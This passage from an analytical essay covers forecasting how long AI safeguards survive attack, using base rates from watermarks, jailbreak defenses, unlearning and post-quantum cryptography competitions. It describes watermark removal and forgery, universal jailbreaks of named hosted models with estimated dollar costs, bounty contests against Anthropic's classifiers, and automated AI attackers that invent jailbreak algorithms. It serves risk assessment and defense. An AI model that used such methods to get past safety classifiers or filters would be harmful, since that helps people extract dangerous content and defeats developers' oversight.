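- Factual passages and code carry less of the watermark, because the right word is often fixed. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia," only "Mathematica" will do.
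- If Claude only proofreads a person's text, its few corrections may be too few to detect.
- Light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will.

Removal tools appeared within days. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 19 one had passed 14,000 stars, a measure of popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub. But SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that such tools often only removed metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark uses neither, and one developer admitted that his tool could not yet do the rewriting needed to remove it. A forecaster should therefore not count these tools as breaks of the watermark.

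Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the tools worked as claimed at the time, because the company had not released a detector. It has since given access to selected regulators, journalists, researchers and others. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, wrote in November that most people still could not test for the mark. Restricting access makes it harder for attackers to see whether their edits worked, but it could also keep a real break out of the public record.

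The table treats removal and forgery as separate events. The green-list design has two rows because it failed in both ways.

| Watermark | Kind of break | Published | Earliest break found | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | Removal by paraphrasing | January 2023 | March 2023 | 2 |
| Green lists | Automated forgery | January 2023 | February 2024 | 13 |
| Stable Signature (images) | Removal | March 2023 | November 2023 | 8 |
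| SynthID-Image | Removal | October 2025 | August 2026 | 10 |
| Claude's text watermark | Removal by full rewriting | August 2026 | Conceded at launch | 0 |
| Claude's text watermark | Forgery | August 2026 | None found | Unbroken at 4 |

Some of these removals may not have been the first. The figure for SynthID-Image also understates the watermark's time in use, because Google deployed it before publishing the paper.

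### When the developer concedes removal

Anthropic never claimed that its watermark would survive a full rewrite, so a tool that removes it by rewriting the text does not count as a break. Calling the watermark unbroken is accurate in that sense, but it could mislead anyone who needs to catch people hiding their use of AI. For that purpose, four months without a reported break are no evidence that the watermark is strong, because Anthropic has already said how to defeat it.

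A forecaster should therefore record Anthropic's actual claim, that a key holder can usually detect Claude's involvement in a long text that nobody has heavily edited. An easy method of forgery or frequent false alarms would break that claim. The statement about light editing is too vague to test unless Anthropic specifies how many words an editor may change and how often the detector should still succeed.

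A watermark is most useful where people have no reason to remove it. A developer can use it to keep AI-generated text out of training data, and a publisher can use it to find passages that a contributor pasted in unchanged. Some dishonest users also won't bother to rewrite a text, and Zhang and colleagues note that weak watermarks can make cheating and misinformation harder.

Watermarks can also help a developer detect when someone has trained another model on its output. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) studies the traces that marked text leaves in a model trained on it, and *TextSeal* (2026) proposes a watermark partly for this purpose. A forger can exploit the same effect by training a model on marked text until its output carries the mark, as in *DITTO*.

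A detected mark is much weaker evidence against a particular person. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark may come from Claude proofreading, translating or summarizing someone else's work. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it will hand in marked text, even though the ideas are the student's own. A missing mark also proves little, since the text may be too short, heavily edited or written by a different model.

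## Choosing which past cases to compare with

The records for image classifiers, model weights and watermarks would each imply a different chance that a new safeguard will last, so a forecaster has to decide which past cases to count. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, which John Venn described in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, and asked whether to recommend the trip to an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both figures could be correct, and he belongs to both groups.

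Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That would settle Venn's case if someone had records of English patients with tuberculosis. Often nobody has such records, because each added detail leaves fewer cases to count. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the difficulty also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency, and that probabilities are fundamentally conditional on something. A forecaster should therefore always state the class along with the figure.

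### One safeguard, several base rates

If a large developer plans to release an open-weight model with a new kind of tamper resistance, the cases in the earlier sections offer at least four base rates for estimating how long the safeguard will last.

| Reference class | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses in the four studies that each attacked many | 42 of 44 | 95% |
| Safeguards built into a language model's weights, counting any attack that restored the harmful behavior | 7 of 8 | 88% |
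| The same safeguards, counting only attacks within the developers' claims | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Four hosted models from large developers on FAR.AI's leaderboard | 2 of 4 | 50% |

A critic of the release would quote 95% and the developer would quote 50%. Both figures are real, but both come from cases that match the release poorly. In the top row, 32 of the 44 defenses were for image classifiers, and attackers could not change the classifier's weights. The hosted models in the bottom row had filters and monitoring that would not protect a downloaded copy. The bottom row also has only four cases. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%, and counting the later universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol would raise the observed rate from 50% to 75%.

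The two middle rows are the better starting point, although eight cases is also a small sample. Which of the two to use depends on the purpose of the forecast. A company that needs the released model to stay harmless should use 88%, the figure that includes attacks outside the designers' claims.

A forecaster can also bias the result by accident, by trying several classes and keeping the one with the most striking answer. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein guarded against this in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), which counts failures among new cryptographic methods. He used all 69 complete submissions to one competition because a pool of his own design would have left him more room to shape the outcome. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had posted the submissions in 2017 as candidates for encryption and digital signatures that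 could withstand quantum computers. A forecaster of AI safeguards can similarly take every defense from one conference or benchmark and set the rules before looking at the results.

### How the record came to contain these cases

Counting defenses that nobody has seriously attacked as unbroken lowers the base rate, often by a lot. In a hypothetical field with 100 published defenses, outsiders have seriously attacked 30 and broken 24. The base rate is 24% among all published defenses but 80% among those attacked. Nobody knows how the other 70 would have fared, so the share of all 100 that would fail under serious attack could be anything from 24% to 94%.

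Other habits push the recorded share of broken defenses up. Researchers want a result they can publish, so they tend to attack defenses that look weak, and these will break more often than defenses in general. They also tend not to publish failures. If the attackers in the example reported only two of their six failed attacks, the record would show 24 breaks in 26 attempts, or 92%, instead of 80%.

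Famous defenses attract more attackers, who expose more of their weaknesses, so an obscure defense with the same weaknesses looks safer. For example, *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) reports that progress against Rainbow, a signature method from 2005, seemed to have leveled off after 2008 until its entry in the NIST competition motivated new work. A forecaster who judges a famous defense by the record of obscure ones will therefore underestimate how quickly it will be broken.

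The NIST competition may show the same effect on a larger scale. Of the 69 submissions, 48 remained unbroken at the end of the first round, and NIST chose 28 of these for further study and dropped 20. By November 2023, researchers had broken 10 of the chosen methods (36%) and only 2 of the dropped ones (10%). Bernstein suggests that being chosen may have attracted more attacks. He also suggests that NIST may have favored fast methods, which may be less secure. Some evidence supports the first explanation. The researchers who developed one attack calculated how much computation it would need against a method NIST had chosen, but not against two similar methods it had dropped. The attack applied to all three, however, so being dropped did not protect the other two.

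Including recent cases also lowers the rate, because attackers have had little time to break them. A list made up only of safeguards that are unbroken today has a failure rate of zero, whatever happens to them later. Failures can also come in clusters. The 10 broken methods fell to only six lines of attack, one of which defeated four closely related methods at once. Clustering makes the rate less certain than it would be if the cases were independent, but it doesn't systematically raise or lower the rate.

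The table's 95% for AI safeguards is probably too high for published defenses as a whole. Counting every published defense would give a rate that is too low by an even larger margin, because nobody has seriously attacked most of them. A developer about to release a widely used model should give more weight to the rate among attacked defenses, because the release will draw attackers.

### Why a cipher is the wrong comparison

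Ciphers also face skilled attackers, and some have lasted for decades, so a developer might argue that a good AI safeguard should be compared with them. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), used almost everywhere since 2001, scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, AES with all its rounds has withstood every significant attack, including secret testing by the US National Security Agency.

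AES won a contest, so comparing a new safeguard with it leaves out the losers. Bernstein cites his own earlier estimate, based on the 15 submissions to the AES competition, that a cryptosystem had about a one-in-three chance of being publicly broken within 12 months. A new AI safeguard is like an entrant whose fate is still unknown, so the fair comparison is with all the entrants.

His count for the later competition gives three rates for such entrants.

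| Group of submissions | Known to be broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All complete submissions | 33 of 69 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 12 of 48 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 10 of 28 | 36% |

Kyber, an encryption method that nobody had clearly broken, belongs to all three groups, so its base rate could be 48%, 25% or 36%. These figures are cautious because Bernstein treated every doubtful case as safe and counted a method as broken only if someone had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to defeat than AES with a 128-bit key.

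He also tested the view that a method is at least 90% likely to be secure once it has survived a round of public review. If each of the 48 survivors had independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of 12 or more failures would have been about 1 in 450. The failures were not independent, so the actual chance was higher, but the view still looks much too optimistic.

### Late failures and near misses

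Some of the failures came after more than a decade. Supersingular isogeny encryption, the basis of a method called SIKE, dates from 2011. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition on July 5, 2022. Less than four weeks later, Castryck and Decru published an attack that broke its smallest proposed version in about ten minutes on a single processor core (*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, 2023). Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that the attack also took under five minutes to solve a weaker challenge version for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. Rainbow was 17 years old and a finalist when Beullens showed that a standard laptop could recover a secret key for its lowest security level in 53 hours on average.

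HAWK, a newer signature method, failed in July 2026 after surviving two years of expert review. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) had announced its promotion eleven weeks earlier, after 18 months of evaluation. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in the field.

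The attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For a small version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but it would also sacrifice much of the efficiency that made HAWK appealing. HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the security vendor Qtonic Quantum (2026).

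Recording HAWK only as "unbroken after two years" would have left out two warnings. The mailing-list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes a statement from May that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed a more complete understanding. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of the designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks "came very close." A person reached similar results later in the same week as the AI attack, which suggests that HAWK would not have lasted much longer without it. Near misses belong in the record of an AI safeguard too, even if they don't count as breaks.

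### How long a known flaw can stay secret

The RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) measured how long software flaws can stay secret after someone has found them. It examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws for which no public fix exists. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after initial discovery. About a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted over nine and a half years. Other people discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile of these flaws within a year.

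The study counts the 6.9 years from when somebody already has a way in, so the figure is not the expected life of a safeguard, and a longer time is worse for the defender. The study can help us judge how much to infer from a lack of reported breaks. If there is a 30% chance that a private group has broken a safeguard, and such a break has a 5.7% chance of becoming public within a year, then a year without news lowers the 30% only to about 29%.

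That calculation applies to groups that keep their methods secret. Academics usually want to publish, so a year without a published success is better evidence that no academic has succeeded. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual, and that it shows how often flaws became public, not how often rivals found them in secret. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted whether a flaw would have a long or short life, so a narrower reference class would not have helped forecast which of these flaws would stay hidden.

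### What ciphers have that AI safeguards lack

Cryptographic methods should last longer than AI safeguards, partly because they have an exact target. NIST required every submission to be at least as hard to break as finding a 128-bit AES key, which it put at about 2¹⁴³ basic operations on an ordinary computer. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" output has no formal definition and that nobody has settled which inputs count as attacks. For example, if a user gives a model a harmful text and asks it to repeat the text, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing from it.

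Cryptographers can also strengthen a cipher by lengthening its key or adding rounds, and they can measure how much strength remains by attacking weakened versions. Anthropic's second result in July 2026 was an attack on AES reduced from 10 rounds to 7. It was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but it still required the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice. Unlearning and tamper resistance have no comparable setting. A developer can train for longer, but nobody has shown that this makes an attack exponentially harder.

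A successful attack on a cipher is often easy to check. Anthropic released code for the HAWK attack, and according to Qtonic Quantum, a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours. Checking whether a jailbroken model has given useful instructions for a weapon takes expertise, and Rando and colleagues note that people without it struggle to judge such answers. Disputes over whether an AI safeguard has failed can therefore last much longer.

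According to the blog post on Anthropic's results, ciphers like AES also last because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key methods such as HAWK and SIKE have less freedom, because they need a mathematical structure that makes a calculation easy for the person with the secret key and hard for everyone else. The post argues that too few people have studied these structures for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. An AI safeguard seems closer to a public-key method, because it has to block dangerous uses of a model while leaving closely related harmless uses intact, and each use it must preserve limits what the designer can scramble.

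Almost half of the submissions to a cryptographic competition failed within about six years despite these advantages, so we should not expect a typical new AI safeguard to do better. Certified defenses for image classifiers come closest to being an exception.

### Whether newer safeguards will do better

The cryptographic record gives little support for expecting a safeguard to last longer just because its design is new. Developers often say that they have learned from earlier failures and that their new safeguard is different. The new design may block every attack that worked before, but fewer people have looked for its own weaknesses. Ducas said that HAWK's designers had wanted to explore "a completely new direction" and had knowingly taken a risk by pushing for maximum efficiency.

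Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on language models may bring no meaningful progress, noting that researchers have still not solved the comparatively simple problem of small changes to pictures after a decade. One reason is that developers can't automatically generate the strongest attacks on language models to train against. For pictures, automated methods found the worst cases better than people could, so developers could use them in training. Text comes in separate words, which makes gradients less useful, and people still find stronger attacks than software does.

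Testing can mislead developers too. If a defense filters answers with the same language model that later judges the test, it will block everything the judge would have marked as harmful and get a perfect score, but it may still let through harmful answers that the model doesn't recognize. A high score on the developer's own test is therefore a poor reason to move a safeguard into a better class.

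Rando and colleagues set out some of the opposing views themselves. Jailbreaks may be a simpler problem in principle than altered pictures, because a developer wants to prevent certain behavior in every context, whereas an image classifier must give any label when the picture calls for it. Other researchers think that a complex system of imperfect defenses could make successful attacks unlikely enough for practical purposes. Attacks are also hard to find, which slows attackers, at least those who rely on software.

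Fabien Roger, who helped design the test for hidden knowledge described earlier, expects research on unlearning to go better than research on jailbreak defenses because unlearning is easier to test. Even a little fine-tuning works so well for an attacker that an evaluator who tries the basic variations should quickly discover whether the knowledge is still there. With jailbreak defenses, strong attacks take much more work and developers can patch attacks one at a time. Roger still considers it hopeless to make a model resist fine-tuning by someone with full access and decent resources.

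If Roger is right, unlearning methods that fail will fail sooner, and one that passes a thorough fine-tuning test will deserve more trust than a jailbreak defense with an equally good score. Unlearning as a whole could still have a very high failure rate. His view depends on developers running the tests well, and most developers of the 2020 image defenses did not, even when they tried adaptive attacks. A forecaster should not assume that later designs are better until outsiders retest a group of newer safeguards and break a clearly smaller share.

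### Features that justify a better class

A safeguard belongs in a better class if it shares a feature with past survivors that past failures lacked, and if people other than its developer can confirm that it has the feature. Selection by experts doesn't qualify on the NIST evidence, since the methods NIST chose had a higher known failure rate than those it dropped. Four features have better support:

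- **A proof that covers the attack in question.** Randomized smoothing has one for small changes to a picture. The better class applies only to attacks within the proof, and no comparable proof exists for jailbreaks or fine-tuning.
- **Dangerous knowledge that the model never learned.** The evidence comes from Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays and from O'Brien and colleagues' tests of filtered models. Outsiders have yet to repeat the tests on filtered models, and an attacker can still supply the missing documents.
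- **Survival of long, independent and adaptive attacks.** Madry's adversarial training has kept its original claim through years of such attacks. In the NIST competition, attackers broke 30% of the submissions in the first round, which lasted about a year, but only 25% of the remainder over nearly five more years. HAWK is a reminder that two years of review may not be enough, especially when earlier attacks have come close.
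- **A measured margin that shrinks slowly.** The 2026 attack on AES reached 7 of 10 rounds, as did the attack from 2013 that it improved on. For an AI safeguard, the nearest equivalent would be a cost of attack that stays far above the claimed minimum through repeated outside tests. A single high price at launch is much weaker evidence, because nobody can tell from it how fast the price will fall.

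## Measuring the effort and incentives behind attacks

How much we can learn from a year without a break depends on how hard people attacked the safeguard that year. Suppose a weak safeguard has a 1% chance of breaking in each hour that a skilled attacker works on it. If attackers spend 5 hours on it in the first year, it has a 95% chance of surviving, so its survival is almost no evidence of strength. If they spend 200 hours, it has only a 13% chance, so a safeguard that survives is probably stronger than that. Forecasters should therefore measure survival in attack effort, meaning the skilled hours, money and computation that people spend trying to break the safeguard, rather than in calendar time.

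### What to record

Counting hours is not enough to measure the effort behind an attack, because an expert can achieve far more in an hour than a beginner. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of hosted models, tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 picked by an experienced attacker. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%.

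The number of independent teams matters because different attackers miss different attacks. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, set three language models to attack AI agents. Together, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone. They also made three times as many attempts, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

The record should describe the attackers' access. In the same experiment, 0 to 1% of attacks succeeded when only the first round counted, but 7.9 to 16.8% did when the attackers could read the replies and try again for up to 15 rounds. The record should also state whether the attackers knew the safeguard's design, because knowing it made attacks on MELON more successful in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

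For automated attacks, the record should also include computation. Researchers often compare these attacks at a fixed number of queries, although some methods use far more computation per query than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead. By that measure, attacking a single model took up to about five times as much computation for some categories of harm as for others. Some attacks developed on one model also worked on another, so a record that counts only the computation used on the target can leave out most of the total.

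### The contests on Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed public records of attack effort concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests to a model and its answers using a written list of what to allow and forbid. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests to defeat them.

In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months on a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

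Anthropic then opened a less restrictive version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. The system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid $55,000 in total.

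The prototype and its successor withstood similar numbers of hours of attack, so the prototype was not necessarily much stronger, even though it lasted two months and its successor lasted less than a week. If the prototype had been as weak as its successor, with one universal jailbreak found per 3,700 hours on average, attackers would still have had about a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

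The public contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them or investigated users who kept triggering them. But participants averaged only about 11 hours each, and many probably tried the same ideas. A single team working for 3,700 hours could have explored ideas in much more depth.

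*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports similar tests of four later setups at Anthropic. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's. A universal jailbreak had to get such answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
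|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final version had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the final version had been no stronger than the system in the row above, 198,000 attempts would still have produced at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. The evidence that it improved on the first system is better, since the same calculation for that system gives about 12%.

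The attacker who found the vulnerability in the final version needed 30 hours, while all the participants together spent 1,736. The 30-hour figure matters to a developer worried about one talented attacker, but a forecaster estimating how much attack effort the safeguard can withstand needs the total, because counting only the successful attacker's time ignores everyone who failed.

The zeros in the last column apply only to participants in the bounty program. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Someone who looked only at the bounty results would have counted that system as unbroken.

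### Expert hours

Specialists can succeed with much less effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading developers' safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second, a roughly fortyfold increase.

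That increase is real progress, but the two figures measure different kinds of work. The testers broke the first model with a flaw that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. For the second model, they had to develop a new attack. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and even after a fortyfold improvement, these experts needed less than one working day to break the second model.

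Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, calls the time needed to break a safeguard a "pretty rough metric." He says in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers put most of their defensive work into a few subjects, so a forecaster should record effort separately for each subject and should not assume the biology figure applies to the others. Davies also says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have improved. Seven hours of the team's work today may therefore be a harder test than seven hours was in 2025.

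### The cost of a jailbreak in dollars

To estimate the cost of jailbreaks for FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them at random. The software discarded combinations that failed on a small sample of requests and ran the rest on a larger set. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72 harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity.

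Finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 for cybersecurity alone. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not break, the researchers estimated that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one existed.

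That $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, calculated from a limited sample with no successes. The software can produce more than 100 million combinations. If one in a thousand worked against Fable 5, there would be about 100,000 working jailbreaks, but a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them 37% of the time. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

FAR.AI used only static attacks, which do not adapt to the target's replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that Fable 5 resists such attacks best. Disguising requests with fixed templates succeeded in 0.04% of about 47,000 attempts, while an automated attacker that revised its prompts based on the replies succeeded in 5% of attempts. Breaking Fable 5 with an adaptive attack could therefore cost well under $14,000.

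GPT-5.6 Sol should no longer count as unbroken in cybersecurity, given the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited. For Fable 5, Franco reports only answers to individual requests. Two types of automated attack, run without a human expert, succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.2% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model, so these figures may overstate how much weaker it is than Fable 5. Many of the requests concerned subjects that FAR.AI did not test, such as misinformation and fraud, and none of the results shows a universal jailbreak.

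### What attackers gain

How hard people try to break a safeguard depends on what they stand to gain. Academics can seldom publish a break of a single little-known defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that published attacks on image defenses usually reveal a new kind of failure and break many defenses at once. A single defense may therefore go unattacked until someone needs it for a larger study.

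A defense may also be too much trouble to run. Carlini and colleagues found 211 papers that proposed distinct image defenses and provided code, but they could get the code working for only 46. Most of the others still didn't run after a few hours of work. Some old defenses are probably unbroken because nobody has been able to run them.

Bounty hunters may stop when the prizes do. The pay is often low. Anthropic's $55,000 comes to about $15 for each hour that people spent on the public contest. If one person had won the $15,000 in the earlier contest, the average would have been less than $5 an hour. Many participants, like hobbyists, presumably came for the challenge or the reputation. Hobbyists can gain attention by jailbreaking a famous new model on the day it comes out, even if the jailbreak works on only one request.

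Criminals have no reason to attack a strong safeguard if a model with a weaker one will do. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers whom one model refuses can shop around for another. As long as Grok 4.5 costs $24 to jailbreak for cyberattacks, few criminals need to spend thousands of dollars jailbreaking Fable 5. Fable 5's record may look better as a result, and it could get worse if Grok's developer fixed the problem. A criminal would turn to Fable 5 sooner if it could do something that Grok 4.5 could not.

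States can sustain long attacks and may gain more by exploiting a break in secret for years than by revealing it. But states that can train capable models of their own have less need to jailbreak someone else's.

An obscure published method therefore attracts mainly academics, if anyone, while a safeguard on a popular product may attract all of these groups. Suppose outsiders spend 20 hours attacking a method in the year after its publication. A company then uses it to protect a major model, and outsiders start attacking it at a rate of 2,000 hours a year. They will spend about as many hours on it in the first four days as they did in the whole previous year.

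### The market price of a flaw

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's strength by the market price of finding a new flaw in it. A company can discover this price by offering a reward and raising it until somebody claims it. If nobody claims $50,000 but someone claims $60,000, the price is between the two. An unclaimed reward is a lower bound on the price, provided that capable people know about the offer, are allowed to take part and expect the company to pay.

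Anthropic's contests allow a rough estimate of the market price of breaking a safeguard. In two months, nobody claimed the $15,000 offered for breaking the prototype. Two days into the public contest, Anthropic offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and someone earned it within the week. The market price of breaking the system in the public contest was therefore no more than $20,000 at the time.

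Hiring people at $100 an hour for the same 3,700 hours would have cost $370,000, much more than the contest did. Contests cost developers little because most participants work for nothing, so a forecaster who recorded only the prize money would greatly underestimate the effort spent attacking the system. Prize money could also overstate that effort. If a company offered $1 million on terms that few experts accept, the unclaimed prize would look impressive even if almost nobody had tried to win it.

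Rewards also compete with other buyers. A criminal who could make $200,000 from a jailbreak won't report it for $20,000, and a researcher who wants to publish may turn down a reward that requires silence. FAR.AI's dollar figures avoid these problems because they measure the cost of a search and do not depend on anyone's willingness to sell. For the same reason, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that they are not market prices.

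### The honeymoon effect

New software often has a quiet period before anyone reports a flaw. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined about a decade of records for popular operating systems, server programs and applications, and found that the first flaw typically took longer to appear than the second took to follow it. If attackers simply found the easiest flaws first, we would expect the opposite. The paper called the quiet period a honeymoon and attributed it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new program. It also found that reused code contributed heavily to new flaws, because attackers already knew that code.

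An AI safeguard with a new design may have a honeymoon for the same reason. If a team needs 80 hours to understand the design and get the code running, a 100-hour test leaves only 20 hours for informed attacks. A team that has already broken a similar safeguard can start almost at once. A record of effort should state how much experience the attackers had with related designs. Forecasters should also be cautious about inferring much from a safeguard's survival through the first few hundred hours, since it may be more likely to break later.

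### AI attackers

AI models can now do much of this work, as the attack on HAWK showed in cryptography. For image defenses, Carlini and colleagues built a test in which an AI agent receives a defense's paper and code and has to write a program that defeats it. The test contains 51 implementations from research projects and 24 from a course. The course implementations are tidier and easier to analyze. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the research implementations.

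The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from later in 2025, reports that a group of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, though they did about equally well on the exercises. These scores are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better. As the cost of such attacks falls, researchers will be able to test hundreds of obscure defenses that nobody has bothered to attack, and many that have lasted a long time could be broken at once.

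AI agents can also invent new attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that had access to more than 30 published attack algorithms and repeatedly tried to improve on them. On requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the agents' best algorithm got past an open-weight safety filter 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published one. Against MetaSecAlign, the agents' algorithm succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. In each test, all the algorithms had the same computing budget.

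Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and the agents did much worse without the library of published attacks. Every published attack may therefore make the next safeguard easier to break, even if the attack was designed for something else. The agents had full access to the weights of the models they attacked or practiced on, so these results apply most directly to open-weight models.

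Automated attacks work on hosted models too. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, reported what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. It only needed to see whether the classifiers had blocked each attempt. Thousands of hours of earlier attacks by people had been good evidence of how well the classifiers would withstand human attackers, but not of how well they would withstand this method. The record should therefore list human and automated effort separately.

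Automated effort also gets cheaper quickly. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Suppose an attacker spends $10,000 a year on attacking a safeguard, and one serious attempt by an AI agent costs $100. The budget buys 100 attempts in the first year and, if the price falls tenfold, 1,000 in the second.

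If each attempt has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance of a break is about 10% in the first year, with 100 attempts, and 63% in the second, with 1,000. The risk rises because the price of an attempt falls tenfold, while the safeguard and the attacker's budget stay the same. If the price fell only fivefold, the attacker could make 500 attempts in the second year, and the chance of a break would be 39%. A developer who points to the unbroken first year is therefore relying on a record of 100 attempts when the safeguard is about to face 500 to 1,000.

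Real costs may fall more slowly than in this example. Experts' wages don't drop tenfold in a year, and an attacker using a hosted model has to pay the developer's price for each reply and avoid being banned. Repeated attempts by the same agent are also unlikely to be independent. But a newer agent may find attacks that the older one would have missed however many times it tried, which would make the second year more dangerous than the calculation suggests.

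Developers can use the same tools. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an AI attacker against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it. The attacker specialized in prompt injection and found more successful attacks than human testers had in scenarios from a 2025 contest. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6. Training the attacker took about as much computation as some of the company's largest runs of that kind, so few outsiders could match it at the time.

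A forecaster should not count this as independent effort, since OpenAI built both the attacker and the defense. It could still make a safeguard last longer by finding and fixing weaknesses that outsiders would otherwise find. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the process each time attackers get cheaper or better tools. With an open-weight model, the developer can do it only before release, while the price of attacking the downloaded copies keeps falling.

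## Calculating the chance that a safeguard lasts

A forecast of how long a safeguard will last combines the record of comparable defenses, the attacks the safeguard has already survived, and the amount of attack still to come. Here, a safeguard is robust if no attack covered by its claim would ever break it, and breakable otherwise. Nobody can directly observe whether a new safeguard is robust, so the calculation starts with the probability that it is.

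### A starting probability

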